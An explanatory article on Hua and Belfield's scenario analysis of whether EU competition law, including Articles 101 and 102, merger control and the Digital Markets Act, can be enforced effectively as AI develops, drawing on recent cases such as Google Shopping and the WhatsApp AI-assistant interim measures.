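# Hua and Belfield on whether EU competition law can be enforced as AI develops

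## The question, the law and the four conditions for enforcing it

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, protects rivalry between companies. It lets a public authority punish firms that fix prices together or abuse a dominant position to shut out competitors, and block mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. In the European Union, that authority is mainly the European Commission, the EU's executive body. For two decades its best-known targets have been American technology companies such as Microsoft, Intel and Google, some of which now also develop AI.

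Shin-Shin Hua, a competition lawyer, and Haydn Belfield, a policy researcher, asked whether EU competition law would still work as AI develops. Both were affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. They looked as far ahead as transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. A law can remain in force but change nothing if nobody can prove a breach or the penalty comes too late. Hua and Belfield therefore asked about "effective enforceability", their term for how well competition law achieves its aims.

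In *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), a post on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Hua and Belfield conclude that effective enforceability stays strong in many possible futures but could weaken significantly in others. "Many" refers only to the number of scenarios. The post assigns them no probabilities, so its conclusion doesn't imply that the law will probably remain enforceable.

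### From the 2021 article to the 2023 paper

The scenario work grew out of an earlier concern that competition law might obstruct good AI governance. In *AI & Antitrust*, published in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen ways in which AI companies might cooperate for the sake of safety, from sharing accident reports to giving away windfall profits, and asked which of them could break the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements. The scenario work instead treats competition law as a way to influence the companies. Belfield presented both lines of work in a 2022 talk in San Francisco, which CSER, the Cambridge centre, lists on its site.

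The short Verfassungsblog post came out on 18 August 2022, in a series on longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the law. According to a note above the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was based on a full-length paper, then unpublished, with Hua as first author. A year later, Hua and Belfield (2023) published *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* on pages 596 to 605 of the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, held in Montréal on 8–10 August 2023.

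The post and the paper differ in the law they cover and in the variables from which Hua and Belfield build their scenarios. These variables are features of AI development that could turn out differently. The post has six: the capability of AI systems, the speed of development, the key inputs, the design of the systems, the number of developers, and the nature of those developers and their relationships. According to its 2023 abstract, the paper drops the design of the systems and keeps the other five.

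That variable ranged from a single goal-directed agent to "Comprehensive AI Services", a model in which many separate systems each perform a different service. Hua and Belfield argued in the post that regulators would find the second easier to deal with. Outsiders could monitor the defined channels through which the services exchanged information, even if the inner workings of each service were opaque, and an authority could break up the company along the boundaries between services. The claim about breakups seems weaker than the one about monitoring. Whether a company can be split cleanly depends on its staff, contracts and computing capacity as well as its software, and Hua and Belfield themselves allowed that several companies could each have a single agent.

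The addition is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation that imposes duties in advance on designated large platforms. The post probably omits it because the EU adopted it on 14 September 2022, four weeks after the post appeared, although Hua and Belfield had described the Commission's December 2020 proposal in their 2021 article. In the abstract, they call the new tools likely to be critical but "largely untested". They also sound more worried than in the post, writing that generative AI could further concentrate power in the largest technology companies. They write that EU competition law would struggle to address that power in some scenarios, but remains a powerful tool in many others.

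### What the law forbids, and when

Four sets of rules matter for the argument. EU competition law also includes rules on state aid (government support to companies), which the 2022 post does not cover.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | When it acts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 101 of the EU treaty | Forbids agreements between independent companies that restrict competition | After the companies have agreed | The Commission and national authorities |
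| Article 102 of the EU treaty | Forbids the abuse of a dominant position | After the conduct | The Commission and national authorities |
| Merger control | Requires companies to notify large mergers and wait for clearance | Before the merger takes effect | The Commission, for mergers above the EU's turnover thresholds |
| Digital Markets Act | Requires designated platforms to follow a list of duties | Before any finding of harm | The Commission |

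Hua and Belfield explain that Article 101 covers gentlemen's agreements as well as formal ones, and also "concerted practices", where rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The rule binds "undertakings", which in EU law means any entity engaged in economic activity, so it can apply to a non-profit organisation. The Commission must prove an agreement's effect on the market unless the agreement is unlawful by its object, as price fixing is.

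One of the fourteen forms of cooperation in the 2021 article is a safety measure that could breach Article 101. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained what Hua and Belfield call the Assist Clause, a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any value-aligned company that came close to building artificial general intelligence. Article 101 does not apply if OpenAI adopts the clause alone, because there is no agreement. But if OpenAI persuades a close rival to adopt it too, the two may have agreed not to compete, and any breach would date from that understanding, even if neither company ever had to act on it. They could still plead the exemption in Article 101(3), but they would have to prove that the agreement brings real gains, that consumers get a fair share of them, that the restrictions go no further than necessary, and that enough competition survives.

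Article 102 concerns what a firm does with its market power, usually on its own. According to the European Commission's factsheet *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2013), the Commission first defines the market by product and territory, then asks whether the firm is dominant there, and finally whether it has abused that position. Dominance is unlikely below a market share of 40%, and is lawful in itself. Examples of abuse are selling at a loss to drive out rivals, charging excessive prices, and refusing to supply an input that others cannot do without. For AI, even defining the market can be difficult because, as the 2021 article notes, the products change quickly and some are still in the laboratory, with no market yet to measure.

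A case takes time (Hua and Belfield say the Google Search investigation took eight years), partly because the accused company has rights. After its investigation, the Commission sends the company a statement of objections. The company may see the file, reply in writing and ask for a hearing. National authorities review the draft decision before the Commissioners adopt it. The company can then appeal to the General Court and, on points of law, to the Court of Justice. The process is shorter if the company offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, which it can do without proving an infringement or imposing a fine.

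Fines are capped at 10% of the company's total worldwide turnover in a year. The European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in anticompetitive agreements* (2013) gives the same method for Article 101 as for Article 102: up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product concerned, multiplied by the duration of the infringement, with adjustments up or down. For example, if a firm had €100 billion in yearly turnover, including €20 billion from the product concerned, three years of infringement at the highest rate would give 0.3 × €20 billion × 3, or €18 billion. The cap would reduce the fine to €10 billion, and it would stay at that amount if the same conduct continued for a fourth or fifth year.

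A rich enough company might then treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Hua and Belfield considered this objection in 2021 and called it overly simplistic. The Commission can also order the company to end the conduct, to supply others on particular terms or, in limited circumstances, to sell assets, and it can charge the company up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. Victims can sue for damages in national courts, sometimes for more than the fine. These measures make it harder for a company to pay the fine and carry on, but most of them still require a finding of infringement first.

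Under merger control, companies notify the Commission before they combine, and it can clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. The Commission can therefore prevent harm rather than undo it afterwards. The weakness is that the duty to notify depends on the form of the deal and the companies' turnover, so some deals may escape review.

The DMA goes furthest in acting early. Colangelo and Ribera Martínez (*The Metrics of the DMA's Success*, 2025) trace it to a belief that ordinary antitrust had failed in digital markets because cases took too long, litigation slowed them further, and even a victory did not restore competition. Under the DMA, the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for certain listed services. The company then has six months to comply with the duties in Articles 5, 6 and 7, and it must show how it complies, whereas under Article 102 the Commission would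 have to prove an abuse. Colangelo and Ribera Martínez doubt that this is as clear-cut as officials suggest, because many of the duties must be specified further before anyone can tell what compliance looks like. The Commission still gives much the same reasons for the DMA. In a speech in New York on 17 September 2026, excerpted on the Commission's news page, Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera said that traditional enforcement "could sometimes come late" in digital markets.

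*Regulating artificial intelligence*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, notes that the DMA's list of services does not include AI as such. The European Parliament's *Competition policy*, on the annual report for 2025, calls on the Commission to use every enforcement tool in the DMA, including inspections and interim measures, and to assess whether the list still fits the market for AI models and chatbots.

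### The four conditions

Hua and Belfield use four conditions to judge whether EU competition law can be enforced effectively. They set out the conditions in the 2022 post and repeat them more briefly in the 2023 abstract.

The first condition is jurisdiction, which means the conduct must fall within the law's scope. A company's location is rarely an obstacle, because the Commission can act against conduct anywhere in the world that has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU, and can hold a foreign parent company liable for what its European subsidiary does. Legal status is a harder problem, because the condition fails if, for example, a state-run AI laboratory successfully pleads sovereign immunity, which shields a state's sovereign acts from foreign courts.

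The law should also be free of loopholes, meaning that its wording, and the way courts apply it, should cover what legislators intended it to cover. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reported in July 2024 that observers saw Microsoft's hiring of staff from the AI company Inflection early that year as a way around the merger rules. A company that hires a whole team of engineers has not formally bought anything. Such gaps may close without new legislation. One respondent in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI governance, observed that courts can already interpret the law by its purpose and so keep up with technology. But this requires a suitable case and a willing court, and the conduct continues in the meantime.

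Detection requires regulators to have the independence, resources and expertise to find an infringement and win the case. A cartel that used advanced AI to conceal its communications could prevent them from finding the infringement. In 2021 Hua and Belfield were fairly confident about detection, because a company that has fallen behind in the AI race has a strong incentive to complain about the leaders. The Commission also grants full immunity from fines to the first cartel member that brings it sufficient evidence. Immunity does not help regulators catch a dominant firm acting alone, because such a firm has no partner to report it.

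The last condition is remedy, the power to repair the harm or punish it. A fine imposed years later, when the rivals have left the market and the offender has already made its profits, does not meet this condition even if the Commission wins on every point of law.

Hua and Belfield write that effective enforceability can depend on a wide variety of factors and that they focus on four "for present purposes". How enforceable the law is judged to be also depends on what one takes its aims to be, and lawyers disagree about that. The 2021 article notes a growing challenge to the traditional focus on consumers, while the 2023 abstract refers to spreading the benefits of AI widely and keeping power out of a few hands. A regulator could keep prices low and still fail to meet the aims in the 2023 abstract.

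### Preparing for several futures

The 2023 paper's subtitle describes a framework for "anticipatory governance", which means preparing institutions for several possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Hua and Belfield take this approach because, as they explain in the 2022 post, experts agree on little about how AI will develop. If a regulator planned for slow progress and AI advanced quickly, its procedures would be too slow when it needed them.

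Hua and Belfield change one variable at a time, hold the rest equal, and ask how well enforcement would work at different points along its range. Speed, for example, runs from step-by-step progress to a "rapid take-off". The number of developers runs from a single leader, through a group of three to five, to tens or hundreds with comparable systems. A regulator can use these variables to decide what to watch for without having to believe any particular prediction. The method is somewhat artificial, since in practice a change in speed would probably change the number of developers too.

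The DMA's history is a fair reason to start early. The Commission proposed it in December 2020, it entered into force in November 2022, and the gatekeepers filed their first compliance reports in March 2024, more than three years after the proposal. Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission enforces Articles 101 and 102, is also being revised, partly to keep up with the digital economy.

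Other work on AI governance supports studying enforcement before asking for new rules. The experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* saw a tension between acting early and the practical difficulty of keeping regulation in step with AI. The paper came to treat the enforcement of existing law, including competition law, as a linchpin of anticipatory governance. Because the survey records expert opinion, it cannot show that enforcement will keep up. The experts ranked regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products before full compliance applies, last among the options for making regulation future-proof. They were more open to regulating access to computing power, which developers need before they have a product to sell.

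## How inputs, speed and capability affect enforcement

### Inputs

The 2022 post on Verfassungsblog lists three inputs to AI progress: new algorithms, computing power ("compute") and data. Any of them could be the bottleneck, the input whose scarcity holds developers back. Hua and Belfield claim that competition law is easier to enforce if the bottleneck is compute. A regulator can measure compute when it assesses a company's market power, and can transfer it to rivals or split it off as a remedy. The claim concerns detection and remedy, two of the four conditions for enforceable law.

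The post lists algorithms, compute and data as inputs, but then compares compute with data and *talent*. Talent may stand in for algorithms, since researchers invent them, but a remedy would affect the two differently. The Commission could order an algorithm's owner to license it, but a researcher whom an authority "transfers" to a rival can resign. The post doesn't explain how enforcement would work if algorithms were the bottleneck.

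*Compute and Antitrust* (2022), a companion post by Belfield and Hua on Verfassungsblog, gives the reasons in more detail. The market power that comes from a dataset depends on how unusual, good and recent the data are and on what the owner may lawfully do with them, so the dataset's size is a poor measure of that power. Giving data to a rival may also conflict with privacy law. Chips, by contrast, sit in large buildings, and the link between compute and the performance of AI systems is better understood. Belfield's 2023 workshop paper, also titled *Compute and Antitrust*, expands on the post and gives the example of splitting a cloud provider (a company that rents out computing over the internet) into two companies with similar numbers of data centres, adjusted for quality.

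Nvidia's attempt to buy Arm, one of the cases in that paper, fits the argument about physical inputs less well than it seems to. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and many of its competitors license Arm's processor designs. The Commission feared that Nvidia would restrict those licences, rejected the commitments it offered and opened an in-depth investigation. American and British authorities also opposed the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it. Merger control worked here, but the input at stake was a set of designs, which, like a dataset, is not physical.

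Recent evidence supports the claim that outsiders can measure compute, at least roughly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match other chips' top speed at one kind of arithmetic. This conversion is imperfect because a chip's usefulness depends on the task, but it is hard to imagine a comparable figure for data or talent.

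Market shares do not settle who is dominant. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google is the largest owner of AI compute, with around 25% of all that has been sold since 2022. The Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40%. In cloud services, CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 67% of worldwide business spending, but that is their combined share. Dominance is more plausible among the chip makers, since all the large compute owners except Google rely mainly on Nvidia.

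Enforcement also depends on which market the regulator measures. The 2022 companion post put Intel's share of the market for GPUs, the type of chip that developers mostly use to train AI, at 62% and Nvidia's at 20%. Intel's share was that high because the count included the basic graphics chips in ordinary PCs, so a regulator who relied on those figures would have investigated Intel instead of Nvidia.

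Developers' use of compute is also hard to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute and own very little hardware, and use is harder to measure than ownership. The estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. The Commission could ask Google for that breakdown.

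Renting compute is a bigger problem when the Commission chooses a remedy. If OpenAI abused a dominant position, an order to sell its data centres would achieve little, because it owns few. The Commission would have to interfere with OpenAI's contracts with its main suppliers, which Epoch AI lists as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and those companies might have broken no law. A rival that demanded access to one provider's chips could also struggle to show that it had no alternative. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers combined probably used less than half.

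The DMA can apply to a company without proof that it is dominant. In a press release of 25 June, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeeper services, although neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds. It pointed to the two providers' capacity and investment, which is the kind of evidence Hua and Belfield had in mind. But it also relied on the cost of switching providers and on the two companies' AI tools and partnerships, which are much harder to measure.

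*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the decision was in draft. Companies usually have six months to comply, so the duties would apply about eighteen months after the Commission opened its investigations in November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, it would grow eightfold in eighteen months.

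### Speed

Hua and Belfield argue that the faster AI develops, the weaker enforcement becomes. A new product may harm competition in a way that existing rules don't cover, or the regulator may finish its case too late for a fine to undo the harm. Speed therefore affects the conditions on loopholes, detection and remedy. The speed of development can also change over time, and the post contrasts the slow progress of chess programs with the fast progress of language models.

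AI assistants show how the law can fall behind technology. EU legislators adopted the DMA less than three months before ChatGPT appeared. The DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants, a category that suited products such as Siri and Alexa. According to *Digital Markets Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission is still considering whether some AI services belong in that category or whether AI needs its own.

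Fast change also makes evidence out of date. In June 2026 the EU's General Court annulled the 2023 designation of Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. The Commission had looked only at data for the three years before the designation and had ignored changes to the service in late July 2023, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026). The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already revoked the designation, as DPA's *Meta loses appeal against strict EU rules for Messenger app* (2026) noted. A decision must fit the facts on the day the Commission adopts it, which is harder to achieve for AI because a year-old file may describe a product that no longer exists.

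Google Shopping is the standard example of late enforcement. Google placed its own price-comparison service at the top of its search results and pushed rival services down. The table compares this case with a recent one about AI assistants on WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app.

| Step | Google Shopping | AI assistants on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct begins | 2008 | Meta announces a ban in October 2025 and applies it from January 2026 |
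| Commission opens formal proceedings | November 2010 | December 2025 |
| First statement of objections | April 2015 | February 2026 |
| Order to change the conduct | June 2017, in a final decision with a €2.42 billion fine | June 2026, as interim measures |
| First court judgment | November 2021 | None reported by early December 2026 |
| Final judgment | September 2024 | None |

The Google Shopping case took almost fourteen years from opening to final judgment. The six and a half years before the Commission's 2017 decision mattered more to Google's rivals than the seven years in court that followed, because an appeal does not suspend a Commission decision unless the court orders it, and Google had to change its search results within 90 days of the decision. The Commission caused part of the earlier delay by spending 2013 and much of 2014 negotiating commitments that it finally rejected.

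The WhatsApp case moved much faster because the Commission used interim measures, temporary orders it can impose before proving an infringement. On 9 June 2026 it gave Meta five working days to let rival general-purpose AI assistants back onto WhatsApp, on the free terms that applied before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the final decision or June 2029, whichever comes first, according to Ribera (2026), *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*.

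An order for interim measures requires an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explains why it found both. Meta appeared to have been dominant in consumer messaging apps since at least January 2023. It then stopped rival AI assistants from using an interface that it had built for other companies and had previously left open to them. In March 2026 Meta let the rivals back in for a fee, but the Commission considered the fee equivalent to a ban. The Commission considered the matter urgent because the market for AI assistants was still young enough for newcomers to challenge the large companies. Ribera added that slow action by authorities in the past might have let dominant companies become entrenched. Hua and Belfield had given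 a similar warning in 2022.

Meta objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. It called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", in a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). It had also told the Commission that AI companies did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments in the full decision, which it published on 20 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Slaughter and May, which represents Meta, says the company appealed to the General Court in August 2026.

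Meta's objection has some merit, because the Commission has not yet proved an infringement and Meta may find the lost fees hard to recover if it eventually wins. But the order only requires Meta to restore the free access it offered AI companies before it changed its policy.

The case suggests that enforcement can work despite fast development, since the Commission issued an order about six months after opening the case. But two circumstances helped. WhatsApp's apparent dominance was in messaging, an established market, so the Commission did not have to measure anyone's market power in AI. It also had earlier terms to restore. If a developer had never given competitors access to its best model, the Commission would have to devise new terms, including a price.

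The Commission has imposed interim measures only twice under its current enforcement rules, which date from 2004, first against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. Interim measures can also expire before an investigation ends. If the WhatsApp investigation took as long as the one into Google Shopping, the final decision would come in mid-2032, three years after the interim order would expire at the latest. The Commission can renew the order, but only if it shows that renewal is necessary.

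### Capability

Hua and Belfield consider levels of AI capability up to human-level machine intelligence and then superintelligence. All else being equal, they expect enforcement to work better when AI is less capable. Once AI is transformative, they argue, a company could make detection harder by using it to hide its part in a cartel or the extent of its market power, for example through better communications, surveillance or financial structures.

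This is more convincing for cartels than for dominance. Cartel members only have to keep their own dealings secret, and their customers may never suspect anything. A dominant firm can't hide from its competitors that it is shutting them out. AI companies complained to the Commission when Meta closed WhatsApp to them. Large-scale computing is also hard to hide. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of roughly 1.5 million American homes. A developer could more easily conceal how capable its unreleased systems were, and an authority that underestimated them might clear a merger it should have stopped.

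Capable AI might also make secrecy unnecessary. In economists' simulations, pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Article 101 requires an agreement or a concerted practice, and if each company's system arrived at the high price independently, there might be neither for investigators to find. That would be a gap in the law, which the post discusses under speed but not under capability.

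In a note to the OECD, quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Artificial intelligence and antitrust issues*, the Commission wrote that "an algorithm remains under a firm's direction and control" and that the firm is therefore liable for what the algorithm does. But this does not make similar prices an agreement, and the article notes that liability also requires intention or negligence. The more independently a system acts, the harder it may be to show that its owner should have foreseen the result.

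Regulators can use AI too, which the 2022 post does not discuss. In Google Shopping, the Commission analysed 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion queries. An AI system could sort through material like that, or the emails of a suspected cartel, much faster than a team of officials. Investigators would have plenty of material for it to analyse, because the DMA lets the Commission demand access to data and algorithms, and the authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act pass on information relevant to competition law.

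Investigators may also benefit from the passage of time. The Commission can generally impose a fine until five years after an infringement ends. If the records survive, a cartel therefore has to hide its traces from the search tools available five years later.

AI tools would not put the Commission on an equal footing with a company it is investigating, because that company may also make the best AI and could keep its strongest systems for itself. The tools also would not shorten the company's defence or appeal by much. AI would probably help the Commission more in finding infringements than in finishing cases quickly.

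Capability also creates wealth, which Hua and Belfield think could either strengthen or weaken enforcement. A company that grew conspicuously rich might provoke a backlash and closer scrutiny. If its wealth were less visible, the result could be "extreme regulatory capture", in which regulators serve the company's interests and lose the will to bring a case. At present the wealth is easy to see. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But a visibly rich company could still capture a regulator by lobbying openly. An authority that relied on one developer's AI for its investigations would also have a reason to avoid conflict with that developer.

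### System design

In 2022 Hua and Belfield expected separate AI services to be easier to monitor and break up than a single agent. AI companies now run teams of agents, which don't fit clearly into either category. Typically, one agent divides a task among several others, which report back in writing. An investigator could read those messages if the company kept them, so in this respect a team resembles a set of separate services. But the agents are often copies of the same model, and each can do almost any part of the work, so dividing them between two companies would achieve nothing unless both received the model.

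That may be less of an obstacle than the post implies. A model is a large file of numbers, so its owner can hand over a full copy and keep the original, which is impossible with a data centre or a research team. In principle, the Commission could order a developer to license a copy to a new competitor. The competitor would still need compute and staff to run and improve it, and each extra copy of a powerful model gives people another chance to steal or misuse it.

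The argument about monitoring holds only if regulators need to see how the parts of a system communicate. In Google Shopping, the most important evidence was where Google placed its own service and its rivals, which was visible from outside the system. The Commission could test a shopping agent similarly, by giving it thousands of purchases to make and counting how often it chose its owner's products. The system's design would make little difference to that test. Internal messages would matter more in a cartel case, where the Commission has to prove that companies coordinated.

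## How the number of developers and their ties to states affect enforcement

### One leader, a handful or hundreds

The 2022 Verfassungsblog post also varies the number of AI developers, from one clear leader to hundreds of comparable developers. The present market seems closest to the middle of that range, with three to five developers, which Hua and Belfield call "mildly multipolar". According to *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, most of the largest technology companies are not serious competitors in the underlying AI models, where newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have done well.

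Hua and Belfield suggest that competition law may be easier to enforce against a monopolist than in a crowded market. An authority should find it easier to prove that a monopolist has market power, and may review its acquisitions more strictly. But Hua and Belfield add that a monopolist could gather so much technology, wealth and power that enforcement weakens.

EU case law supports the point about proof. A company is dominant if it can act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. In AKZO (1991), a case about a chemicals maker, the Court of Justice treated a market share of 50% as evidence of dominance unless the circumstances were exceptional. Authorities also consider whether rivals could enter the market or expand, and whether large customers could switch suppliers. An AI developer with 80% of sales and no close rival would find it hard to deny dominance.

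The Commission must also show what a dominant company did wrong and how this could harm competition. It had to do this in the Google Shopping case, even though Google had more than 90% of general web search in most European countries.

A technical lead is also different from dominance. A developer could have the best model but few customers, or use the model only for its own research and have no sales to measure. Even a high market share may not prove dominance in a young industry. When the EU's General Court upheld Microsoft's purchase of Skype in 2013, it said that large shares in a fast-growing sector with short innovation cycles can be short-lived. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, gives the example of Nokia and BlackBerry, which many people considered unbeatable in mobile phones before the iPhone and Android. A leading AI developer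 would surely argue that its own market share could be short-lived too.

A dominant developer does not break competition law by being better than its rivals. In its 2017 Intel judgment, the Court of Justice said that Article 102 is not meant to stop a company from winning a dominant position on its merits, and that less efficient competitors may leave the market as a result. If a developer pulls ahead because its researchers find a better way to train models, the Commission has no infringement to prohibit. It might have a case if the developer then cut off companies that had built products on its model, so as to take their customers.

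Article 102 applies only to companies that are already dominant. American law also forbids attempts to monopolise a market, but EU law has no direct equivalent. A developer that was not yet dominant could therefore use unfair methods to get ahead without breaching Article 102, although the rules on agreements and mergers would still apply.

A 2023 ruling strengthened Hua and Belfield's point about acquisitions. In Towercast, the Court of Justice held that a national authority can treat a takeover by a dominant company as an abuse even if the deal is too small for merger control. Smaller developers don't face that risk. But a monopolist may have few serious rivals left to buy, and it can grow without buying anyone.

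Hua and Belfield's comparison with a crowded market is less convincing. They define effective enforceability by how well the law achieves its aims, but here they mostly discuss how easily an authority could win a case. If a hundred developers had comparable systems, customers could leave any company that raised its prices, and the Commission would seldom need Article 102. It seems odd to count this as weaker enforcement. Cartels would still be possible, but they would be harder to organise among a hundred companies than among four.

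Enforcement may be most difficult with three to five developers, a case that the post describes but does not analyse. Each could have a market share too small for dominance, and all could keep prices high because each expected the others to do the same. Article 102 covers abuse by "one or more undertakings", so companies can be dominant collectively, but this is hard to prove. In 1999 the Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice because it feared that the three remaining large operators would no longer compete hard. An EU court annulled that decision in 2002. It required proof that the companies could monitor one another and punish any that departed from their common policy, and that outsiders could not undermine that policy.

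AI developers publish many of their prices, which makes it easy for them to monitor one another. But a new model can change the market within months, so a tacit understanding might not last. The Commission has a better chance of preventing a small group of developers from shrinking further, because since 2004 it has been able to block a merger that would significantly impede competition, even if the merged company would not be dominant.

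### How far the DMA reaches AI

The DMA requires no proof of dominance, but it applies only to ten types of service: online intermediaries such as marketplaces and app stores, search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

By April 2026 the Commission had designated seven companies as gatekeepers for 23 services. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists no virtual assistant or cloud service among those services, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the seven companies. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the decision on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services was still pending in early December.

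If an AI assistant is part of a designated service, the duties for that service already cover it. The Commission is monitoring, for example, whether the AI-written summaries in Google Search comply with the ban on favouring a gatekeeper's own services. In January 2026 it opened two proceedings to specify what Google must do for its rivals. One is about giving other companies' AI services access to the Android features that Google's own services use, and the other is about sharing search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web.

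A standalone assistant has no such duties unless the Commission designates it under one of the ten headings. Rules can therefore apply to Google's Gemini when it is part of Android but not to ChatGPT, however many people use ChatGPT.

The two categories that fit best are virtual assistants, which the Commission is still considering for some AI services, and search engines. The argument for treating ChatGPT as a search engine became stronger on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on the risks online services pose to users and society. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that designation under the DMA "no longer looks far-fetched".

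ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, above the DMA's threshold of 45 million a month. But the automatic test also requires 10,000 business users a year, and the company must meet both user thresholds for three years in a row. OpenAI launched ChatGPT search only in late 2024. The Commission could instead designate the service after a market investigation, even if OpenAI is not yet entrenched but will foreseeably become so in the near future. It would then have to decide how to treat conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and that its decision under the Digital Services Act does not appear to separate the two functions.

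The European Commission concluded in its April 2026 review that the DMA needs no amendment for now. It explains in *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers, that many obligations need more time to show their full effect. The Commission can update gatekeepers' duties itself after an investigation, but adding generative AI as a new type of service the DMA covers would take legislation.

*AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* had already argued for that step in 2023. It identifies computing power, a head start, and data from products that people already use as three advantages that could turn early AI developers into gatekeepers. Each new user supplies feedback that improves the system, and people who keep their work in one assistant find it harder to switch. If the DMA covered AI developers, it would bar them from using data from businesses that build on their models to compete with those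 businesses. The paper also cites reports that Microsoft had threatened to cut off at least two customers that were using its search index to build AI tools. That example supports stricter rules for an established platform more than rules for AI developers, since Microsoft threatened to withhold search data.

ICLE warns against acting too early. It argues that AI models have weaker network effects than social networks or marketplaces, because one user gains little when another joins. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have grown as they did if the large platforms could extend their power into AI. Companies are still trying out products and business models, and the DMA's detailed duties could discourage them. The Commission could also mistake a temporary lead for a lasting one.

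The success of OpenAI and Anthropic is good evidence that the older platforms could not keep newcomers out. It is much weaker evidence about whether the newcomers will one day keep others out, and ICLE accepts that the reasoning behind the DMA supports extending it to new AI companies. The dispute depends on how easily users will be able to leave an assistant that stores their history and handles their purchases, which is difficult to predict. Designating a very large assistant under an existing category would be less risky than rewriting the law, because the Commission can withdraw a designation, as it did for Meta's Marketplace. However, the assistant would then be subject to duties that legislators wrote with earlier products in mind.

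### Investments and partnerships

The number of developers is a poor measure of competition if the same few platforms finance them all. The 2022 post includes relationships between developers in one of its variables but barely discusses them. Since then, these relationships have become one of the main tests of merger control.

EU merger control applies only if a deal gives one company lasting control over another, meaning the ability to exercise decisive influence. Microsoft committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but in June 2024 the Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control, so the Commission could not review the investment as a merger.

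Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. The Commission considered this a merger, but Inflection's turnover was too low to meet the EU thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to examine the deal anyway. In September 2024 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, that national authorities cannot refer deals that they have no power to review themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests and the Commission closed the file. The British authority had the power to review the deal and cleared it that same month, so the gap in EU law probably did little harm in this case.

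National laws fill part of the gap. Italy can call in some deals below its normal thresholds, and in 2024 it used this power to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, to the Commission. The Commission approved the deal. The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, whatever their size, but it doesn't let the Commission block them.

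Barnett thinks regulators' concern about partnerships between platforms and developers is misplaced. He argues that these partnerships let each side do what it does best, with platforms supplying money and computing infrastructure and developers doing research, and that fewer developers could afford to enter the market without them. He also finds that developers typically work with several platforms, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut out competitors. He writes mainly about American enforcement but says his analysis has implications for the EU.

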